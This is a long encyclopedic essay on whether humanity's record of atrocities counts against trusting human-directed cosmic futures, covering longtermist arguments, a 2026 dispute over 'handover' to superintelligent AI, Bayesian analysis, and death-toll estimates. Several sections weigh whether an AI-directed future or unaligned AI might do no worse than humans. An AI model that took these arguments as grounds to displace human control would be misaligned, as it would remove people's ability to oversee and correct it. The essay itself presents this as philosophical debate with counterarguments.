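# Humanity's moral track record as evidence against trusting human-directed futures

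## The argument from humanity's moral record

Humanity's moral track record is how well or badly people have treated other people and animals, by some stated moral standard. Much of it is grim, including slavery, wars of conquest, torture, genocide and, today, the close confinement of tens of billions of farmed animals. Some philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this record as evidence about the very long run. They argue that if people have often used limited power badly, there is reason to doubt that they would use vastly greater power well.

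The doubt matters most to longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do now. Many of them have worked to prevent human extinction, a priority that makes most sense if a future with humans in it would be good. AI has made the question more pressing because it could give people far more power than they have ever had, and could also end their control over the future. Here, a human-directed future is one in which the choices of people, whether many or few, set the large-scale course of events. In an AI-directed future, AI systems set that course by acting on their own goals, which may be good or bad.

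### Why the stakes are so large

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any craft could follow. Even so, the Milky Way alone has more than a hundred billion stars, and probes moving at close to the speed of light could in principle reach billions of other galaxies. The usual proposal is an uncrewed von Neumann probe, which lands, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward.

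No ruler or empire has ever controlled more than part of one planet, so the difference in scale is clear. Control might also last longer. Past regimes fell, and their successors could undo some of the damage. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, points out that powerful AI may give people an unprecedented ability to preserve present institutions and values. He argues that it would have been bad for an ancient civilisation to fix its values for all time, and that the same holds for ours.

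Many inhabitants of a human-directed future might be digital minds, which computers could run in enormous numbers. It is an open question whether they would be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake. If so, humanity's habit of neglect, which now affects the animals of one planet, could affect far larger populations.

### The argument in steps

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

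1. Humanity's moral record is bad. Nearly every society has done grave wrongs to people or animals in its power, often without seeing them as wrongs.
2. The record reveals what people value. Conduct is a better guide than professed ideals to how much weight people give to others when it costs them something.
3. In a human-directed future, those values would guide how people use the cosmic endowment.
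4. So people would waste much of the endowment, or use it to do harm.

Bentham's Bulldog argues more briefly for a similar conclusion. He cites the philosopher Evan Williams, who asks for a single past society that did not oppress people on irrelevant grounds, did not fight needless wars or exploit foreigners, and did not sanction torture. Williams doubts there is one. Bentham's Bulldog adds that it would be suspicious if atrocities had run through all of history and then stopped thirty years ago, especially since earlier societies were blind to their own. He concludes that, by default, the future will have atrocities too.

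The argument is an induction from past conduct and needs no theory of human motives. This makes it hard to refute but also rather weak, because a pattern can end when its cause goes away. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that conduct reveals values, which is the premise critics challenge most. People may have done harm mainly because doing right required sacrifice or was dangerous, or because they lacked facts and had not thought the matter through. If so, their settled values (what they would still want with ample resources, good information and time to think) could be much better than their behaviour. Bentham's Bulldog is sceptical. He observes that most people who become convinced that they ought to give up meat or donate to effective charities don't do so, and he expects world leaders to treat unwelcome moral advice from an AI the same way.

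The premise that human values would guide the future is less secure than it looks. Several powers competing for space might have to spend their resources on conflict or rapid expansion, a possibility Bentham's Bulldog also raises, and most of the endowment's value could then be lost even though nobody wanted that. Technical success in AI alignment makes the premise more plausible, because systems that faithfully do what their users ask would tie outcomes more closely to human wishes, but it would not improve those wishes.

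### Waste and abuse

The argument's conclusion covers two quite different outcomes: waste, in which people create little value from resources that could have supported a great deal, and abuse, in which they use those resources in ways that cause great suffering.

A civilisation could waste its resources without doing anything widely recognised as wrong. A rich and peaceful one might keep a few star systems for its own comfort and leave the rest empty, or fill them with monuments. It would then forgo most of the value within its reach, according to moral views that count it as good to bring happy people into existence. Bentham's Bulldog thinks nearly all the standard views in population ethics imply that this is good. He finds it hard to believe that people in the far future will care much about creating as many flourishing lives as possible, and people who see no loss in lives that never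 begin would not regret leaving galaxies empty.

Abuse is harder to dismiss on any moral view. It could include factory farming on other worlds, settlers choosing to recreate ecosystems full of starving and hunted animals, and digital minds that suffer while doing useful work. Indifference is enough to cause any of these, just as farmed animals suffer because people want cheap meat, not out of a wish to hurt chickens. Bentham's Bulldog worries more about wild animals than farmed ones because, he says, most people would be glad to see factory farms go if that were easy, but most want to keep wild nature as it is.

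Waste and abuse also call for different evidence. People spend most of their money on their own households, which suggests that rich people will not spend much on strangers. That is evidence about waste, but it hardly shows that rich people will torment anyone. Evidence about abuse comes from how people treat those who cannot resist them, and how often they notice mistreatment.

### The absolute claim and the comparative claim

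The claim that humans would use the universe badly can be absolute or comparative. The absolute claim is that human control would go badly, while the comparative claim is that it would go no better than control by AI.

A made-up scale shows how the absolute and comparative claims differ. On this scale, 100 is the best possible use of the endowment, 0 is a universe with nothing good or bad in it, and a negative score means that the bad outweighs the good. If a human-directed future would score 5 on average and an AI-directed one −20, the absolute claim is true, because people would squander nearly everything, but the comparative claim is false and people should keep control. If both would score 60, human control would go fairly well, but results alone would give no reason to prefer either future.

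Humanity's record bears directly on only one of those numbers. Even a very dark record cannot establish the comparative claim by itself, because that claim also requires some estimate of what AI systems would do. Much of that debate concerns misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended, but an AI-directed future could also come about if people deliberately put a system with good goals in charge.

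The two claims also have different practical implications. If the absolute claim is right, preventing extinction is worth less than longtermists have tended to assume, and improving the character of the future is worth more. The comparative claim, if right, weakens the case for keeping AI under human control, but only partly, since people alive today have their own reasons for not wanting to lose control. Bentham's Bulldog makes only the absolute claim. He considers misalignment a serious risk, and the remedies he proposes are better collective decision-making, research on AI consciousness, and AI systems with good moral character.

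### Control by many people and control by a few

A human-directed future could be the work of billions of consumers and voters or of one person with a loyal army of machines. Different parts of humanity's moral record are relevant to each case. Where power is widely spread, the best evidence is ordinary behaviour, including what people buy, what they vote for and how much they give away. Extremely cruel people tend to have little influence in a large population, but a blind spot that nearly everyone shares, such as indifference to some class of beings, would survive any number of fair elections.

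When a few people hold power, the average person's morals matter much less than how those few are selected. Those who fight their way to the top may be unusually ruthless, and once there they have little need to consider anyone else. Bentham's Bulldog compares them to medieval kings, who did not need to take peasants' interests into account. A small group could also be unusually thoughtful, so the range of outcomes is wider at both ends, and evidence about the median household is little help in predicting either extreme.

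### How the debate developed

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AI systems would make good successors to humanity, raising the possibility that people might reasonably hand the future to an unaligned AI. That same year, the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis listed reasons an expanding civilisation might deliberately cause suffering, including labour, experiments, threats, revenge and sadism. In 2022 he compared the arguments for and against the value of human expansion and concluded that its expected value was not highly positive.

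Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, predicted in 2023 that people will use aligned AI mostly to raise their own consumption. He built on this in 2024 to argue that, by utilitarian standards, an unaligned AI would not clearly do worse than humans. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that a nearly ideal future is a narrow target, and that even a society free of obvious horrors could fall far short of it. Tom Davidson asked the same year whether a takeover by a human using AI might be worse than a takeover by AI itself.

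### The dispute of November 2026

For most of this time, only specialists took part in the debate. In late 2026 the general press began covering a related question, whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society, and urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published an adapted text, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on its website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. A week earlier, the essayist Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) had described "handover" as a vision in which humanity cedes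 its future to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort, with no say in where civilisation goes. She had met this view repeatedly in San Francisco, among people who regard it as one of the better outcomes.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, as well as public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but Mills noted that he had also spoken of many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both supported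 human control without naming Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day in a post that Castro (2026) quoted at length in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) explained that Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks has clear benefits in many cases. In the terms used here, automating such tasks does not amount to an AI-directed future, though delegating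 enough of them might come close to one.

Not everyone accepted Amodei's denial. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with every public statement by Amodei that he knew of. Williams (2026), however, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Amodei's and Altman's stated positions differ little. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Castro observed that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's.

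The case for handover that Mills reported rests on competence, and humanity's moral record hardly figures in it. Proponents argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters and keep people from harming themselves better than any person can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that if the software has a lower crash rate than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop. Because this argument relies on human error in tasks such as driving and medicine, it would work just as well if humanity's moral history were spotless.

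Other supporters' reasons also have little to do with past atrocities. Ball told his Harvard audience that the consensus exists because people think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. An AI developer who spoke to Teslo did not prefer a handover, but he saw no alternative after superintelligence and feared extinction more. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom she quotes, would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique of the company, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) does cite the moral record. CA23 lists among the points in Anthropic's favour that modern humans "are not that moral", and suggests that this plausibly motivates its pursuit of power. CA23 is an outsider guessing at a motive, and Anthropic has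 not given this reason.

An AI's competence does not show that it has the moral character to direct the cosmic endowment. Crash statistics can settle who should drive because nearly everyone wants fewer deaths on the road. People do not agree to the same extent about what to do with a galaxy, and an AI could be superb at medicine while pursuing worthless or cruel ends. Amodei replied on different grounds, writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He likened the issue to the old argument over autocracy, where faster decisions do not justify the loss of self-government. Someone who agrees with him could accept the whole argument from humanity's record, and even the comparative claim, and still refuse to hand over control.

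## What past conduct can show about future conduct

Forecasters cannot observe people's settled values directly, so they have to infer them from the behaviour of people who were mostly poor, hurried and badly informed. Since the same cruelty can come from fear, error or indifference, even a long list of atrocities is weak evidence about whether atrocities would continue in better circumstances. Looking at how conduct changed as circumstances changed is more informative.

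### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the scarcity explanation, people do harm mainly because doing right has been costly or dangerous for them. A conscript may fire on a crowd because his officers will shoot him if he refuses. According to the ignorance explanation, people do harm mainly because they lack facts or have not thought the matter through, as when an angler sincerely believes that fish feel nothing. The remaining possibility is settled indifference, where people's settled values include little concern for the victims, so neither money nor knowledge would change much.

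These explanations predict different things when people grow richer, learn more or gain power over others.

| Explanation | People grow richer | People learn more | People gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Harm falls once avoiding it is cheap relative to income | Little change while doing right stays costly | Harm falls, because the powerful have less to fear from doing right |
| Ignorance | Little change, unless wealth also buys education and time to think | Harm falls | The same mistakes do more damage |
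| Settled indifference | Harm continues, and grows where it supplies something people want | Little change | Harm grows, because victims can no longer resist |

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, describes a model of how scarcity could hide good values. In the model, a person's satisfaction is U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself, y is what she spends on others, and each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. If, for example, f(x) = 100 ln x, then another unit spent on herself is worth 100/x to her, while a unit spent on others is always worth 1. She therefore keeps the first 100 units and gives away the rest. With 50 units she gives nothing, and anyone who knew her only then would think she was an egoist, but with 10,000 she gives 9,900.

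The same model also shows why abundance is no guarantee. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that y need not be altruistic. Some people might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. People with great wealth would spend it on whichever desire fades slowest, and the behaviour of poor people is a bad guide to which desire that is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to correct many errors of fact and reasoning, but they doubt that most people will want to act on the results of open-ended moral reflection. They compare this to buying a birthday present for your partner even though you suspect that years of ethical thought would lead you to stop favouring your partner over strangers. Similarly, politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but seldom ask whether it is wrong. This is a problem for anyone reassured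 by the idea that past wrongs came from ignorance. Even if reflection would lead people to good values, the future will follow their current values if they never do that reflection.

### How far one observation should move an estimate

Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

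Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start at even odds between two hypotheses about past harm, that it came from settled indifference or that it came from removable causes, which include both scarcity and ignorance. A harmful practice then persists after it has become much easier to give up. Persistence is more likely under indifference, so we give it a probability of 0.8 on that hypothesis and 0.4 on the other. The ratio is 2, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of indifference, a probability of about 67%. Some decades later the society abolishes the practice. If reform has a probability of 0.3 under indifference and 0.6 under removable causes, the ratio is one half and the odds return to even.

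So after a society commits a grave wrong and then ends it, an observer can be exactly as uncertain as before. This result depends on probabilities that people will disagree about. The probability of reform under indifference is especially hard to judge, because reforms can happen for reasons other than moral insight. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, or because trading nations had reason to conform. If so, 0.3 is too low. At 0.5, the reform would only bring the odds down from 2:1 to 5:3. Those pressures may also disappear, because treating workers well may no longer be profitable once machines do the work.

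Historical cases are also rarely independent. Suppose ten countries adopt the same cruel farming method. Multiplying by 2 for each country gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for indifference. But if nine of them bought the equipment from the first and followed its example, the evidence from each later country depends on how probable its adoption was given that the first had already adopted. If that probability is 0.9 under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the nine later cases add no evidence. Likewise, many countries abolished slavery under British pressure, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, so their decisions are not all independent evidence of conscience.

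Past reforms are better evidence about how humans will treat one another than about how they will treat beings who cannot speak up. Much moral progress happened because people who suffered discrimination protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens cannot do any of this, and developers could design digital minds never to complain.

### Williams's two arguments

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that liberal Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe when it is serious and large in scale and many members of the society share responsibility for it. In his view, good intentions don't prevent people from doing terrible wrong. He supposes that some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition, but their lives were still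 moral disasters. He assumes that moral claims can be objectively true, so a whole society can be wrong about them.

Williams's inductive argument generalises from the blind spots of earlier societies. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much wrong remained. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, which suggests that his generation is probably not the one.

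Modern societies may be better than Rome at exposing moral error because they have mass literacy, science and a free press. That would weaken the inference from past to future moral error but not remove it, since these institutions already existed when segregation was normal. Williams thinks rapid social and technological change makes confidence less reasonable now than it was in Rome.

Williams's disjunctive argument doesn't rely on history. He asks readers to imagine a society arranged exactly as they think best, and then to count the ways in which it could still be horribly wrong. It might be mistaken about who has moral standing, what counts as harm, how to punish, what the rich owe to the poor, or what the living owe to future generations. Many of these errors have an opposite that is just as bad. A country can fight too many foreign wars, or too few if it has a duty to rescue people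 from tyrants. There may also be errors nobody has thought of. His example is the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness that can never express itself.

Even small risks add up. If a society faces 15 independent risks and has a 90% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all of them is about 21% (0.9^15). Williams uses a more generous 95%, which raises the chance to about 46%. With either figure, a society that is right to be confident about each of its practices should still expect to be badly wrong about at least one.

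The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but they probably are not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a society's moral thinking is generally sound, in which case it avoids each risk with 99% probability, and a 50% chance that it is poor, in which case it avoids each with 81% probability. The average is still 90%, but the chance of avoiding all 15 rises from 21% to about 45%. If a society always avoided either all of the risks or none, that chance would be 90%. Moral risks often depend on the same underlying question. Whether animal suffering matters much bears on farming, fishing and laboratory experiments, so listing these as three separate risks partly counts one doubt three times.

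Williams points out that dependence can also work in the other direction, because some errors exclude each other. A court, for example, cannot punish the same criminal both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another and each had a 5% probability, the chance of making one of them would be 75%. That leaves a 25% chance of avoiding them all, compared with 46% if the errors were independent. The only general objection he sees to his conclusion is that moral catastrophes might be impossible for some systematic reason, such as there being no moral facts. His conclusion is thus fairly robust, though the precise percentages are not. Even the example with sound and poor moral thinking leaves a 55% chance of at least one catastrophe.

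The implications for a human-directed future are less clear. Williams attributes past wrongs more to blind spots than to ill will, which fits the ignorance explanation. His remedies also fit it, because faster intellectual progress, savings to pay for moral emergencies, and institutions flexible enough to change course all depend on people acting on what they learn. The disjunctive argument applies to anyone who must answer many hard moral questions, including an AI system, so it supports the absolute claim but not the comparative one.

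### Moral beliefs or lack of resources

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "moral catastrophe" more broadly than Williams does, to mean any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame. They write that slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment arose "not out of resource constraints, but out of prevailing moral beliefs". If that is right, scarcity does not explain some of the worst episodes in history, and wealth alone would not prevent new ones.

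The contrast is too sharp, because beliefs and costs are hard to separate. Slaveholders had a financial interest in believing that slavery was just. Williams grants that those in the American South were right that abolition would damage their economy, though they were wrong to think the damage could justify keeping slaves. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill, in an earlier book, credits moral change with ending slavery and passes over revolution, war and the payments that bought off slaveowners. If it took an army or a large payment to make owners stop, mistaken belief was not the only obstacle to ending slavery.

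Even if prevailing beliefs were the main cause of a wrong, that would not show whether it arose from ignorance or settled indifference. A belief is a form of ignorance if people would abandon it given better information and honest reflection, but it reflects what they value if they would still hold it.

The problem has not gone away, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose own leading example from the present is animal farming. They also list what other moral outlooks would regard as a catastrophe today:

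| Moral outlook | Catastrophe in today's world |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are eroding |
| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage is normal, marriage and birth rates are falling, and gambling and drug use are common |
| Pro-life ethics | Doctors and patients carry out more than 70 million abortions a year |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases, and immigration laws limit freedom and make the world poorer |
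| Environmentalism | People are changing the climate, destroying ecosystems and wiping out species |
| Communism and some forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and worker alienation prevail |

These six outlooks show that contentment is a poor test of moral success, because most people today carry on quite happily with practices that some serious moral view finds appalling. A rich future society might do the same. The outlooks need not imply that extinction would be better or that the world is getting worse. They also aren't six independent pieces of evidence against humanity, since they differ on what is wrong and some of their remedies conflict. A libertarian atheist could reject most of the list.

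MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that failure on one would spoil success on the rest. In their simple model, five independent factors can each take any value from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. As with Williams's 15 risks, this low result depends heavily on independence, and a society wise enough to get one thing right may well get others right too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be one sixth, or about 0.17.

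### Misanthropy as a verdict on humankind

Some philosophers condemn humanity as a whole, not just particular practices. Ian James Kidd's *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (2021) defines misanthropy as systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind "as it has come to be". Its target is the ways of life that people have built together. It need not involve hatred, and a misanthrope can love and admire individuals.

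The philosopher David E. Cooper argues that human failings are ubiquitous and entrenched, meaning that they occur almost everywhere and are built so deeply into institutions and habits that a little moral effort will not remove them. Kidd borrows this argument to reply to anyone who would blame only psychopaths or exceptional conditions such as civil war.

Cooper's main evidence is the treatment of animals. *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity*, Kidd's review of Cooper's book, explains why Cooper objects to describing meat-eaters as merely inconsistent. Most people would rather admit to bad logic than to callousness or wilful ignorance, and blaming bad logic makes education look like the solution. In Kidd's example, a shopper who buys cheap chicken and tells himself it is ethical meat has to make an effort to stay ignorant.

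The ignorance explanation has difficulty with people who avoid information, because more information will not help them. Yet their self-deception also counts against complete indifference, since someone who cared nothing for chickens would not need a comforting story about them. These people may care, but too little to pay more for dinner. That is closer to the scarcity explanation, and it leaves open what they would do if the ethical meal cost the same.

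David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to have children, bases one of his arguments on the harm humans do. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast amounts of pain, suffering and death. Humans are such a species, so people have a presumptive duty not to create more of them. Benatar (2015), in *We Are Creatures That Should Not Exist*, adds that if another species were as destructive, people would quickly recommend against bringing more of its members into existence.

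Benatar thinks it is very hard to show that the good humans do outweighs the harm once animals are counted. He doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder, and he excludes benefits to future generations, since those people would not exist if everyone followed his advice. But his claim that humans "will probably go on causing" harm assumes that the pattern will continue, which is what a longtermist wants to find out. The argument applies most directly to one more birth under present conditions, and much less to a civilisation that no longer farms animals or burns coal.

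Kidd says the misanthropic verdict needs no theory of human nature. The historian Rutger Bregman has argued that most people are decent deep down, and Kidd answers that even if this is true, it makes no difference to whether modern ways of life deserve condemnation. That seems right about blame, but Bregman's claim still matters for forecasting. If decent people behave badly because of the systems they live in, they might behave better under different systems.

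Kidd argues in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy* that social practices and institutions encourage people to develop and exercise their failings. An entrenched institution can keep a harmful practice going long after its costs have fallen, even among people who would not choose it afresh. Persistence is therefore more likely under removable causes than the 0.4 in the Bayesian example implied. If the figure were 0.6, persistence would move the odds only from even to 4 to 3. Entrenchment is still a concern for the long-term future, because a civilisation might carry its institutions into space before reforming them.

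### Whether evolution discredits human values

Moral history is one reason to doubt that AI systems should serve human preferences, and the origin of those preferences may be another. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) suggest that an AI that faithfully served human preferences might be as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, given how people have behaved. Most of their paper concerns evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped human values in a way that leaves people without good grounds for them.

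In a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. The debunker argues that evolution worked like the pill, favouring whatever attitudes helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were morally correct.

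Such an argument does more damage the wider its scope. Local versions challenge particular values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution, or the preference for one's own species, and leave others intact, so people could correct the faulty ones before handing anything over to AI. Global versions challenge all moral values. Dale and Saad describe an extreme version on which human values are mistaken beyond repair, and observe that people then could not even make a reasonable guess at what to give an AI instead. Telling it to follow the true moral theory would not help, because the judgement that it should do so also comes from the discredited values.

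Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and do not claim that they succeed. Some critics say that the same reasoning would discredit too many other beliefs. Others try to avoid the problem by holding that moral facts depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, though Dale and Saad doubt that this avoids it entirely. They conclude that even an unsound argument can reasonably lower confidence in some values, so any plan for aligning AI has to allow for values that change under criticism. They favour an approach modelled on a parliament, in which several moral views share influence.

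The global version also fits badly with the argument from humanity's record. Calling slavery an atrocity is a moral judgement, so if evolution has discredited every human moral judgement, it has discredited that one too. Local versions avoid this problem. Someone can consistently use a concern for suffering to criticise tribal loyalty, provided that the concern is better justified than the loyalty, though philosophers disagree about whether it is. Even then, the evolutionary explanation does not show whether people would give up a debunked preference on learning where it came from. Some may still prefer their own tribe and see nothing wrong with doing so.

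### Condemning the record by human standards

A common reply to both the misanthropes and the debunkers is that the people who condemn humanity's record are human and judge it by human standards. If human values were entirely bad, slavery would not horrify so many people. Kidd notices the same irony in Cooper's book, which makes its case against humankind through honest use of the human capacity for moral reflection.

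The reply does show that human values include standards by which people can criticise human conduct, and that at least some people take those standards seriously. This rules out the crudest inference from the record, that whatever people did is what they fundamentally want. It also gives defenders of human control a reason to value reflection, because the criticism arose through reflection.

Condemnation of past conduct does not show that better standards would prevail. The people who condemn a practice may be few, and may not be in charge. Standards can also coexist with the conduct they forbid. The Romans, for example, took pride in their civilisation and still crucified people. People today lose nothing by denouncing Roman slavery, and would probably denounce it even if they would behave no better in a similar position. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that modern people naturally approve of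 modern values because they grew up with them, so each generation's low opinion of its ancestors is only weak evidence of progress.

People are about equally likely to despise dead wrongdoers whether past wrongs came from settled indifference or from causes that can be removed, so their contempt is only weak evidence for either explanation. Condemnation is stronger evidence of removable causes when it comes from people who still benefit from the practice, and much stronger when they then give it up at a loss to themselves.

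## The historical record of atrocities and reforms

Britain's abolition of slavery may be the best example of a society giving up a profitable cruelty at its own expense. Atrocities are far more numerous, and their causes varied. They included scarcity, false belief, obedience, hatred and ambition, some of which a richer or better informed civilisation would shed sooner than others. The Atlantic slave trade, the Holocaust, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the Rwandan genocide differ enough to help separate these causes.

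### How historians count the dead

Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, defines mass killings as large, coordinated campaigns of lethal violence that systematically target civilians. He puts the death toll since 1900 at between 80 million and 200 million, compared with about 34 million soldiers killed in battle in the twentieth century. The range is wide because many records are poor and scholars disagree about which deaths to include.

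Historians seldom have a list of an atrocity's victims. If the killers kept files, researchers can count the deaths recorded in them. Otherwise, they usually compare the population before and after the killings, and a modest error in either figure can greatly change the estimated death toll.

The Holocaust is the best documented of the four cases. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* puts the number of Jewish victims at six million, based on German documents and demographic data from before and after the war. About 2.7 million died at five killing centres, for which transport records survive, and about 2 million in mass shootings and related massacres in more than 1,500 places. Nazi Germany and its allies also murdered around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war and millions of other people. Some of those tolls are much less certain, such as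 the museum's estimate of 250,000 to 500,000 Roma.

There is less documentation for Rwanda, where Hutu extremists organised the slaughter of the Tutsi minority in 1994. Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, explains that a reliable toll depends on how many Tutsi lived there beforehand and how many survived. If 650,000 lived there and 150,000 survived, 500,000 died, but if the census had missed another 150,000, the toll would be 650,000. Human Rights Watch concluded that at least half a million people died, including about three quarters of the country's Tutsi. Witness accounts do little to establish the total, because estimates for a single site often differ by a factor of ten. According to an article in ROAPE, a journal of African political economy, UN experts estimated in December 1994 that 500,000 people had died, while the new government spoke of more than two million. Verpoorten rejects a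 later claim that only 200,000 Tutsi died. Most scholarly estimates fall between half a million and about 800,000.

Estimating a famine's death toll requires estimating how many people would have died anyway. For China's Great Famine, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The top figure comes from the historian Frank Dikötter, who assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand a year. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, finds that rate implausibly low, because it had probably been about 25 per thousand shortly after the 1949 revolution. Because China had roughly 650 million people, raising the assumed normal rate by one per thousand lowers a three-year toll by about 2 million. Ó Gráda prefers the specialist demographers' range of 18 to 32.5 million, but the political scientist James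 C. Scott, in the London Review of Books, called Dikötter's estimate "not preposterous".

Historians estimate the size of the Atlantic slave trade by counting voyages. SlaveVoyages (2008), an essay accompanying the main database of the trade, estimates that 12.5 million captives left Africa and 10.7 million landed, so roughly 1.8 million died at sea. The database has some record of about 85% of the voyages that carried captives, but fewer than a quarter of its records give the number who boarded, so its editors infer many of the missing numbers. More than 200 ships apparently arrived with more captives than they left with. Some scholars prefer a higher total of about 15.4 million departures. None of these figures includes people who died on the way to the African coast or the generations born into slavery in the Americas.

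### Why people took part

Leader Maynard rejects popular accounts that blame mass killing on madness, an innate taste for violence, or orders nobody dared refuse. Campaigns that last for months or years need too many participants for most to be mentally ill, and armies and secret police forces sometimes go to great lengths to weed out sadists. If people had an innate taste for violence that emerged whenever order broke down, nearly every war would bring mass killing, and most do not. Some perpetrators were coerced, but only a small minority seem to have killed because refusal meant death, so the frightened conscript, whose case fits the scarcity explanation well, is not typical.

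Ambition for profit and indifference to the victims account for most of the Atlantic slave trade, with hatred and obedience playing little part. Conquest and disease had killed much of the native population of the Americas, leaving colonists short of labour, but the planters and merchants who profited were hardly acting out of need. SlaveVoyages notes that Europeans who thought about the trade at all once saw no moral difference between shipping Africans and shipping textiles or wheat. Beliefs about African inferiority also contributed, though slave owners had an obvious interest in holding them.

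The Holocaust had much more to do with hatred and false belief. Nazi leaders imagined that Jews were directing the Soviet war effort and conspiring against Germany at home. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) counted words for mental states in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda. Words attributing feelings to Jews became rarer in the years before systematic killing began in July 1941, and words attributing plans and intentions to them became more common afterwards. This suggests that propagandists first played down Jews' capacity to suffer and later presented them as cunning enemies, although only 58 of the 210 months studied had enough text to analyse.

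Scarcity explains little about the Holocaust, since Germany was an industrial country with famous universities. Obedience doesn't fully explain it either. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning described a German police commander who offered to excuse older men who felt unable to shoot the Jews of a Polish village. About a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward. The others had no reason to expect execution for stepping forward, but they would have left the killing to their comrades.

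Scarcity mattered far more in the Chinese famine. Ó Gráda cites data in which China had the lowest income per head every year from 1952 to 1957, and he argues that a country twice as rich would have suffered much less. Yet Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent high famine mortality. The food was in the wrong places, largely because officials fixed each region's grain deliveries in advance.

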